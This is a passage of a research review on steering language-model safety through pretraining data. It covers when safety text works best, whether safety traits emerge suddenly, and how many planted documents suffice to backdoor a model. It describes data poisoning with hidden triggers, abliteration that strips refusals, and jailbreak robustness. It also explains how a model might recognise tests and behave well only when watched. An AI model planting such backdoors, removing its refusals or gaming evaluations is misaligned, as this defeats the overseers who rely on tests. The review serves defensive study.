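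They added reflections to 51.4 million documents, about 10% of the corpus. Half of this text came from documents that a classifier had rated harmful and half from documents it had rated safe. The classifier was very cautious, and when a stronger model re-read 975 documents with the worst rating, it found 61% benign. The reflections therefore covered a good deal of ordinary text as well as harmful text. The reflections totaled 2.7 billion tokens, about 0.55% of the training data.

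The five main models had 3 billion parameters each and trained on 500 billion tokens. One trained on the ordinary corpus, and another on the corpus with harmful documents excluded from the loss. A third trained on the reflections throughout pretraining, which Minder and colleagues call alignment from token zero. A fourth trained on the same reflections but did not start until midtraining. These two models trained on each reflection once, while the fifth trained on each one twice, once during pretraining and once in midtraining. All five then had the same supervised fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the same voice as the reflections.

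The team tested the finished assistants on 678 multiple-choice questions about the constitution, where one of the four options follows it. The token-zero model scored 66.7% and the ordinary model 55.2%. Midtraining reflections had little effect on the score. On moral dilemmas that the training text did not target, the token-zero model chose the risky action 18 percentage points less often than the ordinary model and 19 points less often than the midtraining model. The improvement was largest for deception, power-seeking, privacy violations and gaming a measure of success.

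However, the ordinary model made the fewest risky choices in dilemmas about whether an AI accepts correction from humans. This exception matters because developers who had given a model the wrong values would need it to accept correction.

Timing had a different effect in jailbreak tests. Across eight sets of attacks, all three models with reflections were more robust than the ordinary and filtered models, but the midtraining model and the model with both kinds of exposure were more robust than the token-zero model. Minder and colleagues suggest that recent exposure to the reflections strengthened the refusals that the models learned in post-training. None of the models with reflections refused harmless requests noticeably more often.

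### A larger advantage in larger models

The team had run the same comparison on models with 1.7 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. The table shows the advantage of the token-zero model in percentage points:

| Test | Over midtraining, 1.7 billion | Over midtraining, 3 billion | Over ordinary, 1.7 billion | Over ordinary, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky choices in dilemmas | 4 | 19 | 2 | 18 |
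| Hardest constitution questions | 7 | 14 | 6 | 18 |

On the full set of constitution questions, the advantage over the ordinary model was about 11 points at both sizes. In jailbreak tests, the midtraining model matched or slightly beat the token-zero model at both sizes.

Minder and colleagues conclude that small experiments may underestimate what early intervention can do. The larger model's result on the dilemmas is unlikely to be due to chance. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points, as assumed earlier for Tice and colleagues, a 19-point difference between two single runs is about 4.5 standard errors. The smaller model's 4-point difference is about one standard error, so it could be noise. The increase from 4 to 19 points between the two model sizes is about 2.5 standard errors.

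The cause of the increase is harder to identify. The larger models had nearly twice as many parameters, five times as much training text, a different architecture and about five times as many documents with reflections. They may also have understood the questions better. At the smaller size, the ordinary model scored 26% on the constitution questions, barely above guessing, and all five models made similar choices in the dilemmas. If small models can't answer a test reliably, it will hide differences in their values, and those differences will seem to grow when larger models can answer it. Two sizes are also too few to extrapolate the advantage to a model with 100 billion parameters.

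### Post-training has to match

Before post-training, the reflections had hardly changed the 3-billion-parameter models' choices. The token-zero base model scored 52.1% on the constitution questions and the ordinary one 49.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce. On the dilemmas, they differed by only 2.8 points. Most of the advantage appeared after fine-tuning on conversations in the assistant's voice.

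To see whether this match was necessary, the team fine-tuned the models on the same prompts with their original answers, which other systems had written. The token-zero model then lost its advantage in the dilemmas. Its advantages on the constitution questions and jailbreaks depended less on the match, although the mismatched answers made every model easier to attack. The attack success rate rose from 12% to 39% for the model with both kinds of exposure. Minder and colleagues use the term "persona binding" for the connection that post-training must make between the assistant role and the character the model learned in pretraining. This fits the persona selection model, in which post-training selects a character that already exists.

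They also tested whether the assistant used anything it had learned only in pretraining. For each of five articles of the constitution, they removed every post-training example that cited it. The token-zero model still cited the missing articles, at 21% of its usual rate on average, while the ordinary model never did. The citations must have come from pretraining, though citing an article is easier than acting on it.

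Further tests at the smaller size suggest that the voice of the reflections matters. With third-person reflections or plain summaries of the documents, scores on the constitution questions stayed close to the ordinary model's. First-person reflections may work better because they more closely resemble the assistant's later answers.

This dependence may be inconvenient for developers, who often change their post-training recipe after pretraining has finished. A new recipe could lose the benefit of reflections that they can no longer change. But the match did not require many safety examples. The token-zero model kept its lead on the constitution questions and dilemmas when the team varied the share of safety conversations in post-training from 0% to 60%.

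### What survives later changes

Minder and colleagues then tried to disrupt the finished assistants. One method was abliteration, which finds the direction in a model's activations that best separates harmful requests from harmless ones and removes it from the parameters. This makes the model much less likely to refuse. Another was to replace the usual conversation format with a plain one that the models had not seen in post-training.

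Both changes made all the models vulnerable to harmful requests, and the models with reflections lost the most robustness. The token-zero models still did best on the constitution questions and dilemmas. Minder and colleagues take this as evidence that values lie deeper in the model than refusals.

But the comparison is uneven, because abliteration targets refusals. It is unsurprising that it removes them and leaves choices between two actions largely unchanged. A fairer attack on the model's values would remove the direction that separates risky choices from safe ones, or fine-tune the model on examples of risky choices. The token-zero models have not been tested against either attack, and Tice and colleagues' models, which had trained on accounts of aligned AI, still became broadly misaligned after harmful fine-tuning.

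The team also continued training the assistants on 60,000 examples from chemistry education, as a company might. All the models did worse on the constitution questions and dilemmas, but the token-zero models kept their lead. The success rate of direct harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and the token-zero models had no clear protection. When the team included 3,000 safety examples from the original post-training data, the rate returned to about 2% for every model, and most of the other losses disappeared too.

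This is good news for a developer who controls the fine-tuning, because adding 5% extra data solved the problem regardless of the pretraining. It also weakens the case for intervening early to prevent accidental damage. That case is stronger when people fine-tune an open model without including any safety examples.

### Why the timing results differ

The experiments seem to disagree about when safety text works best:

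| Experiment | Test | Timing that worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Baek and colleagues, 300 million specialised tokens | Loss after fine-tuning | Throughout pretraining, then fine-tuning |
| Baek and colleagues, 30 million specialised tokens | Loss after fine-tuning | Last tenth of pretraining, then fine-tuning |
| Sam and colleagues, ordinary decoding | Harmful passages and requests | From 20% or 60% to the end |
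| Sam and colleagues, tag-guided decoding | Harmful passages and requests | From the start to the end |
| Minder and colleagues | Constitution questions and dilemmas | Throughout pretraining |
| Minder and colleagues | Jailbreaks | Midtraining, with or without earlier exposure |
| Tice and colleagues | Choices by the base model | Midtraining or later |

In all of these experiments, "early" text continued until the end of pretraining, so models that saw it earlier also saw it over a longer period. The results can therefore show that long exposure is better or worse than late exposure, but not that the early part of training is special.

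The results disagree partly because the studies measured different things. Late text worked well when the test was close to the training text or to post-training. Tice and colleagues' documents described situations like those in their questions, and Minder and colleagues' post-training included examples of refusing harmful requests. Throughout-training text had its clearest advantage on dilemmas that neither pretraining nor post-training had targeted. Plausibly, a model can learn a specific response quickly at the end of training but needs to see values applied in many contexts before it extends them to new ones. But the midtraining model saw the same reflections on the same documents, so the variety of the reflections alone can't explain its weaker result. If variety matters, it must be because the throughout-training model saw the reflections alongside the rest of its training over a longer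 period.

The number of exposures doesn't explain much of the pattern either. Minder and colleagues' token-zero and midtraining models each saw every reflection once, and the model that received both treatments saw each one twice but did not make clearly better choices. Tice and colleagues got a larger effect on base models with a tenth as many documents by adding them late. Repetition does matter when there is very little text, as in the experiments with 30 million or fewer tokens of music. Many safety datasets are this small, so the best timing for them may differ from that for 2.7 billion tokens of reflections.

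The learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the parameters, is harder to rule out. Developers usually lower it to zero near the end of pretraining. Text seen then has a good chance of having a lasting effect because little or no later training can overwrite it, but each step also changes the model less. Minder and colleagues' midtraining model trained on all its reflections while the learning rate was falling, whereas the token-zero model trained on about nine tenths of them at the full rate. The midtraining stage also took about 73,000 steps, compared with 25,000 for the ordinary final stage it replaced, because each document with a reflection took up a whole training sequence. The midtraining model may have failed to acquire the values because the reflections came late, or because the learning rate was too low for such a broad change.

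How well the training data matches post-training could explain why similar interventions last in one experiment and fade in another. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, post-training was not written to match the documents, and it narrowed the differences between models. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, post-training did match the reflections, and the differences between models widened.

The evidence so far suggests that adding safety text late in training is a reasonable way to make models resist jailbreaks, since it costs less than adding it early and works at least as well. For broader values, the case for starting early rests mainly on one pair of models with 3 billion parameters.

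### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate these explanations by training four kinds of model on the same ordinary text and the same set of reflections, with each model training on every reflection once. The models would differ only in when the reflections appear, and the set would be small enough to fit into a tenth of the run. The first kind would train on the reflections only in the first tenth of pretraining, the second only in the tenth just before the learning rate starts to fall, and the third only while it is falling. For the fourth, the reflections would be spread evenly over the whole run.

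If early training matters most, the model that saw the reflections first should have the best values, even though it saw none afterwards. If long exposure matters most, the model that saw them evenly throughout training should do best, and the other three should be similar. If the falling learning rate explains the earlier results, the two models with late exposure should differ sharply, although they saw the reflections at nearly the same time.

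Each base model would then go through two kinds of post-training, one on answers in the voice of the reflections and one on ordinary answers. An advantage that appeared only with the matching answers would suggest that it depends on the match between the reflections and the post-training answers. The researchers would test all the models on jailbreaks, constitution questions and dilemmas, and repeat the tests after harmless and harmful fine-tuning to see which effects last.

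The dilemmas showed no clear effect in the 1.7-billion-parameter models, so the experiment would probably need 3-billion-parameter models. Pretraining one takes about 6,300 processor-hours, based on Minder and colleagues' figures. Three runs for each of the four timings would take about 76,000 processor-hours, a little less than four of Tice and colleagues' runs. Post-training would add comparatively little.

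Even this design would leave out large-scale reinforcement learning, the later stage that matters most for current commercial models. None of these studies of timing includes it. Minder and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, as did Sam and colleagues, while Tice and colleagues added preference optimisation. OpenAI's experiment with documents about AI did include reinforcement learning, but it added the documents at only one point in training. Minder and colleagues note that some companies now use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, and they leave open whether persona binding would survive it. Elasticity gives little guidance here because it compares the sizes of fixed datasets, whereas in reinforcement learning the model produces its own training text and a reward determines what it learns from that text. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks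 by any available means could work against values from pretraining for far longer than 60,000 chemistry examples did.

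## Do safety properties appear gradually or suddenly during pretraining?

To correct a model partway through pretraining, a developer needs some warning. If a tendency to deceive grows steadily over hundreds of billions of tokens, tests on partly trained copies of the model can reveal it while there is still time to change the data. But a tendency that develops within a few thousand steps may appear between two tests, with no sign of it in the earlier results. Since 2022, researchers have debated whether capabilities appear suddenly, mostly by comparing finished models of different sizes.

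### The argument over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On a set of short sums, for example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero, and accuracy rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. In Google's LaMDA models, the same rise came at 68 billion. In a safety-related example, Gopher models gained the ability to classify toxic comments at 7.1 billion parameters. Nobody could have predicted these gains by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The paper warns that risks such as inadvertent deception might emerge in the same way.

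Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from the scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and counts as correct only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p¹⁰:

| Accuracy per token | Whole answers correct | Wrong tokens per answer |
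|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

An improvement in per-token accuracy from 80% to 95% therefore looks like a jump from 11% to 60%. Small test sets exaggerate the jump, because a model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a hundred questions.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on GPT-3's multiplication and addition. When they counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they kept the strict scoring but asked many more questions, even the smallest model did better than chance. They also looked at abilities that earlier researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large public collection of tests. More than 92% of these cases used either exact matching or multiple-choice scoring. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that, on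 six emergent tasks, the loss was already improving in models whose scores were flat.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks abrupt only on an all-or-nothing measure. For safety, that measure is sometimes the relevant one. A person following a model's instructions for a dangerous ten-step procedure needs every step to be right, so the chance of success could jump from 11% to 60% even though the model improved smoothly. Developers can still get a warning from the smooth improvement if they measure accuracy step by step.

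### Jumps that survive a change of metric

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues compared models by pretraining loss rather than size. They saved checkpoints of models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters during training on up to 3 trillion tokens, and ran 12 tests on each checkpoint. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which covered exam questions and mathematics problems in English and Chinese, every model stayed near chance until its loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, this threshold remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability the model assigned to the right answer.

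The change at that point may only be that the model learns the question format. Madaan and colleagues saw a model learn quite suddenly to answer exam questions with a letter. Du and colleagues used only all-or-nothing scores for the mathematics problems, so that threshold could be the kind of illusion that Schaeffer and colleagues describe.

Sudden jumps may also come from chance differences between training runs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained hundreds of small models to add numbers and tested them on longer sums than they had seen. At many model sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size, but someone who trained only one model per size would see a sudden jump at the size where most runs began to succeed.

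They found similar clusters by varying the data. They took a 0.5-billion-parameter model, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and continued training it on news articles mixed with MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs failed to answer in the required format and scored near zero. With 10%, some runs failed and others scored 25% or more. With more than 20%, every run scored at least about as well as guessing. At 10%, the two clusters also appeared in the loss, so they can't have been created by the scoring.

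If dangerous behaviours cluster in the same way, a single run without them is weak evidence that a corpus is safe. Suppose a corpus gives each run a 30% chance of acquiring some harmful behaviour. The behaviour would be absent from a single run 70% of the time, and from all of three runs 34% of the time. However, resetting two parts of a trained model only roughly approximates retraining it from scratch, so these clusters may not match those in full pretraining runs.

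Singular learning theory also gives a reason to expect some real jumps. In the formula given at the start, a simple solution is more probable until the model has seen enough data, after which a more accurate one becomes more probable. With the constants used there (κ = 2 and δ = 0.001), the probability of the simple solution falls from 90% to 10% between about 17,300 and 22,200 examples. The change in loss is tiny, but if the two solutions behave differently in rare situations, the model's behaviour in those situations would change quickly.

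### Abrupt gains under a smooth loss

The total loss usually falls smoothly, but this doesn't show that a model learns everything smoothly. It averages over many skills, and if each skill improves suddenly at a different time, the sum can still be a smooth curve. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method for finding such hidden gains, which has three steps:

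1. At regular points in training, find the directions in parameter space along which the loss curves most sharply, and keep those along which it falls over the whole run.
2. For each token in a test set, estimate how much of the change in its loss came from movement along each direction.
3. Group the tokens whose loss changed at similar times along the same direction.

The new method was first tried on a 9-million-parameter model that learned to add three-digit numbers. Grouping digits by their ordinary loss curves separated the hundreds from the tens, but did not separate out the digits that required carrying a one, which made up at most about half of any group. The new method produced a group in which 97% of the digits required a carry. About 36% of the new method's groups showed a jump after the overall loss had levelled off, while none of the ordinary groups did.

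In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, the method found groups of tokens that matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after a sentence's first clause. The average loss in these groups was still smooth, with jumps only along single directions, so tracking the loss on a particular kind of text may also miss some of these changes. The method needs very frequent checkpoints and a lot of computation, and nobody has shown that it works on models of the size used in safety experiments.

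### Following a single run

Most claims about emergence come from comparing separate models of different sizes. In the middle of a run, however, a developer is working with a model of fixed size, and only the amount of training changes. Public model families such as Pythia and OLMo include checkpoints saved throughout pretraining, so researchers can give the same test to each checkpoint from a run. Because the checkpoints come from one run, differences in starting parameters can't explain changes in the test results.

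Du and colleagues found that a small model and a large one trained for less time got similar scores at the same loss, which suggests that size and training time are partly interchangeable. But they used a fixed corpus, whereas experiments on safety data change it. Two models with equal loss on ordinary text could behave very differently if only one had trained on accounts of misbehaving AI.

Widely spaced checkpoints can make a gradual change look sudden, or separate changes look simultaneous. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), BERT, an older Google model, seemed to improve its use of short and long contexts all at once, but this happened late in training, when checkpoints were further apart. In a modified version of BERT, the improvements came one after another while the loss fell smoothly. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that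 several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time. Because the measures agree, the abrupt change is less likely to be an artifact of scoring.

A jump may also reflect a change in the training data. Tice and colleagues saw an unexplained fall in misaligned choices early in midtraining, in the model trained on misaligned text throughout. The fall coincided with a new data mixture that included many multiple-choice questions, so the model may have become more aligned or only better at answering multiple-choice questions. Testing every checkpoint on harmless questions in the same format would help distinguish these explanations.

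### Character traits over pretraining

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* follows four traits through 17 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3: evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humour. At each checkpoint, the researchers described a character called Alex who either had the trait or had its opposite, and let the model continue a story about him. Another model discarded continuations that were incoherent or out of character. The researchers then averaged the activations for each kind of Alex and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a persona vector, v, which they tested by adding it to the model's activations, h, as it wrote:

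h + c · μ · v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, μ is the typical length of the activations at that layer, and c sets the strength. Activation lengths change a lot during pretraining, so scaling by μ makes checkpoints comparable.

The vectors worked very early in pretraining. The one for evil was at full strength after about 12 billion tokens, or roughly 0.2% of pretraining, but humour was barely steerable even by the end. The traits may have formed earlier than these results suggest, because the method can't find a vector until the model writes coherent text. A trait that seems to appear suddenly may therefore do so partly because the method has only just started to work.

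After that, the vectors changed gradually. Their cosine similarity to the final vector started at about 0.3 and rose steadily, with most of the change early on. A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, while unrelated vectors in such a large space would have a similarity near 0. Evil characters also became more sadistic as pretraining went on.

Early vectors could still steer the finished assistant, but post-training weakened some of them. Preference optimisation did most to weaken the vectors for evil and sycophancy, while supervised fine-tuning weakened only the one for impoliteness. The paper concludes that post-training adjusts how strongly traits are expressed without erasing them.

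This persistence is less clear for evil, the trait that matters most. In a replication on Apertus, another open model, vectors for evil extracted before the model had trained on 13 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens had almost no effect on the finished assistant. Even in Olmo 3, it is uncertain whether a single direction persists. Three vectors for evil, extracted separately from descriptions, dialogues and stories, had cosines below 0.5 with one another, yet each made the model more evil. Several different directions can evidently have this effect, so an early vector may work without being the one that the finished assistant normally uses.

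The paper recommends intervening early in pretraining, while these traits form. But its evidence shows when a model becomes able to portray an evil character, which any good predictor of fiction and forum posts must learn to do, rather than when it becomes more likely to act as one. Sam and colleagues' results also count against a critical period at the very start, since models that first saw safety text after 20% of pretraining were often as safe as those that saw it from the beginning.

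### Predicting memorisation

Memorisation is the closest thing to an example of a safety problem that can be predicted before training ends. A 2023 study by Biderman and others found that a large model's own checkpoints are better predictors of what it will memorise than smaller, finished models are. They take this as a sign that studying a model during training can reveal information that comparing finished models misses. This is plausible because a checkpoint has the same size and starting parameters as the finished model, while a smaller model does not, even if it is trained on the same text in the same order.

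A developer who wants to protect private text needs forecasts that catch nearly every passage the model will memorise. Suppose the finished model will memorise 1,000 private passages, and an early checkpoint flags 300, of which 270 are correct. The precision is 90%, but the recall is only 27%, so the developer would miss 730 passages. Part of this gap is unavoidable, since a checkpoint can't have memorised text it hasn't seen. The developer could place a sample of each sensitive kind of text early in the run to learn how readily the model memorises that kind, and then remove or rewrite the rest.

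The same approach might work for jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues found that weaknesses depend heavily on the particular pretraining run, so a run's own checkpoints may predict the finished model's weaknesses better than other models do. To test this, researchers could give the same post-training to checkpoints from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through a run, and see how early the jailbreaks that are most effective on the finished model start to work.

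Social bias is a less promising case for now. Biderman and colleagues suggest that developers could rebalance the data if a bias began to grow, and cite early work on predicting bias. But the tests of gender bias that van der Wal and colleagues used were too unreliable for a developer to tell a growing bias from noise.

### Properties that depend on a capability

A safety property is most likely to change suddenly when it depends on an ability the model does not yet have, such as recognising a test. To behave well only when it is being watched, a model has to notice the signs of a test, infer that its answers will affect what happens to it, and act on that inference. If each step has a 30% chance of success, the model will stage good behaviour in about 3% of tests. If each chance rises to 90%, it will do so in about 73%. The developer would see safety scores improve and have no reason to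 suspect a problem.

Other properties could change in similar ways. A safeguard that works in English may seem sound until the model learns to read the language or code an attacker uses. Filtering out dangerous knowledge may work until the model can derive the missing facts. A sudden change can also make a model safer, for example when it learns to recognise toxic comments or follow an instruction to refuse.

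Simple tendencies, such as rudeness or agreeing with the user, require little beyond fluent writing, so they can form early and then change gradually. A model probably learns facts gradually too, although its score on a test that requires combining them may rise suddenly. Early reflections helped the larger of Minder and colleagues' models more, but this result is hard to interpret because the smaller model may not have understood the test. It would help to test checkpoints of the larger model and compare the results with its loss at each one, since its early checkpoints should be about as capable as the finished smaller model.

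### What a developer could watch for

AI companies already compare a training run's loss with the forecast and investigate if the two diverge, according to Biderman and colleagues. For safety, a developer could also track held-out loss on small sets of relevant text, such as virology papers, refusals and stories about AI, and the log-odds of misaligned choices, which can shift before the choices themselves change.

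To anticipate sudden changes, developers have to track the abilities behind them. One such ability is recognizing tests. A developer could measure it by asking checkpoints to tell test prompts from ordinary requests, or by training a probe to do so from their activations. Once a model can make this distinction, good scores on obvious tests are weaker evidence of safety, and the developer should rely more on dilemmas hidden in ordinary tasks.

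To test compliance with harmful requests, the developer would also have to give some checkpoints a short, standard round of post-training. This is most useful just before and after a change in the data mixture, with extra checkpoints around the change. Persona vectors could supplement these tests, but the changes in Olmo 3 and Apertus suggest that researchers should extract them again periodically instead of relying on an early set.

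Tracking many measures produces false alarms. With 40 measures at 100 checkpoints, and an alarm whenever a score moves by three standard deviations, chance would cause about 11 alarms per run. Most of these would be removed by requiring a change to persist over several checkpoints and appear in more than one kind of test.

Acting on a correct warning can also be risky. Kangaslahti and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which noisy data or a change of training algorithm during an abrupt transition significantly reduced the model's final performance. A developer who finds a problem during such a transition may do better to return to a checkpoint from before it began, train one branch on the corrected data and another on the original for a few billion tokens, and compare them before choosing one.

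## How much data does it take, and can small training runs predict large ones?

A developer who knows what kind of text would make a model safer still has to decide how much of it to use. Tice and colleagues added about 5.5 billion tokens of documents about well-behaved AI to a corpus of 550 billion, or about 1% of the text. To get the same effect in a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a developer would need about 150 billion tokens of these documents if the effect depends on their share of the corpus, but only 5.5 billion, less than 0.04% of the corpus, if it depends on the total amount.

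Whether harm depends on the share of harmful documents in the corpus or on their number also matters for filtering. Suppose a filter misses 1% of harmful documents, and the developer moves to a corpus 27 times as large. The filter works as well as before if the share matters, but if the number matters, it can miss only about one harmful document in 2,700 to give the same protection.

The mixture laws that capability researchers use make predictions from each type of data's share of the corpus. Most safety experiments can't show whether safety depends on the share of certain documents or on their number, because the corpus size is fixed, so doubling the number also doubles the share. To separate the two effects, researchers have to add the same documents to corpora of different sizes.

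### Planted documents and hidden triggers

Research on data poisoning has come closest to doing this. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were planted to produce four behaviours. Three were meant to appear when the prompt contained a trigger, a rare phrase: writing gibberish, repeating private instructions, and complying with harmful requests. The fourth, a preference for one product or a belief in a false fact, needed no trigger. All except compliance with harmful requests measurably survived supervised fine-tuning and preference optimisation. Gibberish survived even when the planted text made up only 0.001%. But every model trained on the same amount of text, so a given share always meant the same number of planted tokens.

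A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities then varied the amount of ordinary text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of four sizes on about 20 tokens per parameter. They planted 100, 250 or 500 documents that linked a trigger to gibberish, with an average length of 1,680 tokens. With 250 documents, the planted text came to 420,000 tokens in every corpus:

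| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of planted text |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

The share falls about 22-fold from the smallest model to the largest, but the trigger worked at every size. Souly and colleagues measured success by perplexity (the exponential of the loss), which is high for unpredictable text. The trigger raised perplexity by more than 200, and a rise of 50 already meant noticeable gibberish. With 100 documents, the trigger failed at every size.

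In this comparison, larger models also had larger corpora. They might learn more from each document, which could by chance cancel the effect of the extra ordinary text. Souly and colleagues therefore also trained the two smaller models on half and twice as much text. The results stayed similar over this fourfold range, which is better evidence that the number of documents matters. The team trained each combination with three seeds, making 72 models, far more than most safety experiments use.

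Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they continued pretraining a 6.9-billion-parameter model with planted examples that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of planted examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended mainly on how many the model had trained on. The attack required more examples when many of them appeared in the same training step. They suspect that the number of steps containing planted text also matters.

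They then had a program search for simple formulas that fit the results. For pretraining, the formula it found does not contain the size of the corpus at all. For fine-tuning GPT-3.5, it found

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^b)

where n is the number of training examples and b is the number of planted ones. According to this formula, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises the number of planted examples needed for 80% success by only about a sixth. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit about as well. The number also depends on the training settings. When they lowered the learning rate to a sixteenth in the GPT-3.5 experiments, the number needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90.

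The two studies' results seem to conflict on whether such behaviour survives post-training. Gibberish survived in Zhang and colleagues' models, but when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned their German-switching model on 2,000 examples of English answers to German questions, the trigger almost stopped working. The results may differ because this fine-tuning directly opposed the planted behaviour. Zhang and colleagues' post-training didn't address gibberish, but it did teach models to refuse harmful requests, and compliance with harmful requests was the one behaviour that didn't survive.

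### Why a disposition may behave differently

Ordinary text doesn't contain a rare trigger, so adding more of it doesn't teach the model a different response to the trigger. In contrast, web text contains many accounts of AI systems, and a larger corpus contains more of them. According to the persona selection model, a base model's predictions about how an AI assistant behaves depend on the characters in its training data. If so, a fixed number of new documents about well-behaved AI should change those predictions less in a larger corpus. Their effect could then depend on their share of all text about AI, which no mixture law measures.

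Producing gibberish is also a very simple behaviour, because the model only has to learn one association, whereas a disposition such as honesty has to show up in situations that the documents never described. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more documents. They chose behaviours they could measure during pretraining, because compliance with harmful requests is informative only after the model has learned to refuse them.

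Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a behaviour somewhere between the two. They planted short texts that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, with no trigger. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on about 40 tokens per parameter, and varied the planted share. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to new statements favouring the chosen company than to the same statements with the names swapped. The table gives the increase over a clean model of the same size, averaged over three pairs of companies:

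| Parameters | Planted share | Planted tokens | Base model | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.001% | 26,000 | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points | 5.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points | 1.5 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points | 2.7 points |
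| 709 million | 0.1% | 28 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points |

In the base models, similar numbers of planted tokens had similar effects, even though one model was 11 times as large as the other. But when planted tokens made up the same share of the training data (0.001%), the effect was 3.0 points in the smaller model and 11.1 in the larger. The pattern also holds for the other model sizes, with the log-odds shifts in all 15 poisoned base models falling within 0.1 of the curve 0.9 · m/(m + 325,000), where m is the number of planted tokens.

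But this experiment can't settle the question, because every model was trained on the same number of tokens per parameter. The results would look the same if larger models were more sensitive to a given share, in proportion to their size. Each run also drew on only 40 distinct texts, so a higher dose meant repeating them more.

After supervised fine-tuning on data with no planted text, the number of planted tokens no longer predicted the effect. At the highest share of planted text, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. A law that described the base models well would have badly overestimated the effect on the larger models after fine-tuning.

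### Effects that depend on the share

Some evidence suggests that the share matters for some other properties. *Hubble* (2025) studies memorisation with models of 1 and 8 billion parameters, each trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with and without inserted passages. It reports dilution, meaning that a model memorises the same passages less well when the rest of the corpus is larger. Its design is better than Graf and colleagues' for testing this, because it varies the amount of text while keeping the model's size fixed.

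The share is also a natural measure when unwanted text does general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the training tokens and measured the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The increase was approximately

C · ε^a

Both C and a changed during training and grew with model size. The effect here is a loss of general quality rather than a safety behaviour, but the changes in C and a show why a law fitted to small models may fail for large ones.

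They also explain why a non-integer a is surprising. Training on clean data brings a model to a point where small changes in its parameters barely affect the loss. If a small share ε of corrupted text moves the parameters by an amount proportional to ε, the loss should rise in proportion to ε², so doubling the share would quadruple the increase in loss. To explain other exponents, Halder and colleagues analyse a simple regression model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. Limiting the influence of extreme examples protects this model from corrupted data but also discards some useful information.

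In that model, the exponent depends on the amount of data relative to the number of parameters. With a typical value for how common extreme examples are (q = 4 in the paper's notation), the exponent is 2/3 when data and parameters grow together and 3/2 when data is much more plentiful. A tenfold increase in the corrupted share therefore multiplies the damage by about 5 in the first case and 32 in the second. Language models are far more complicated, but the calculation suggests that a dose law fitted to small models with one ratio of data to parameters may not hold for large models with a different ratio.

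### A safety quantity that small models can forecast

Wu and Wei have shown that researchers can forecast at least one safety-related quantity from small models: the error of a linear probe or similar classifier, measured as 1 − AUROC. They trained probes on 20 base models from five families, using up to a million labelled examples for each of six tasks, such as recognising false statements and harmful requests. With plenty of labels, the error approaches a floor that falls as a power law in model size:

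E(N) = A · N^−α

where N is the number of parameters in billions. With n labels, the error is

E(N, n) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B/(B + n√N)

The last fraction is the remaining share of the distance between chance (0.5) and the floor, and it shrinks sooner in larger models. For Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba, recognising false statements gives A = 0.15, α = 0.22 and B = 3,400. A 7-billion-parameter model should therefore have a floor of 0.098 and an error of about 0.14 with 10,000 labels.

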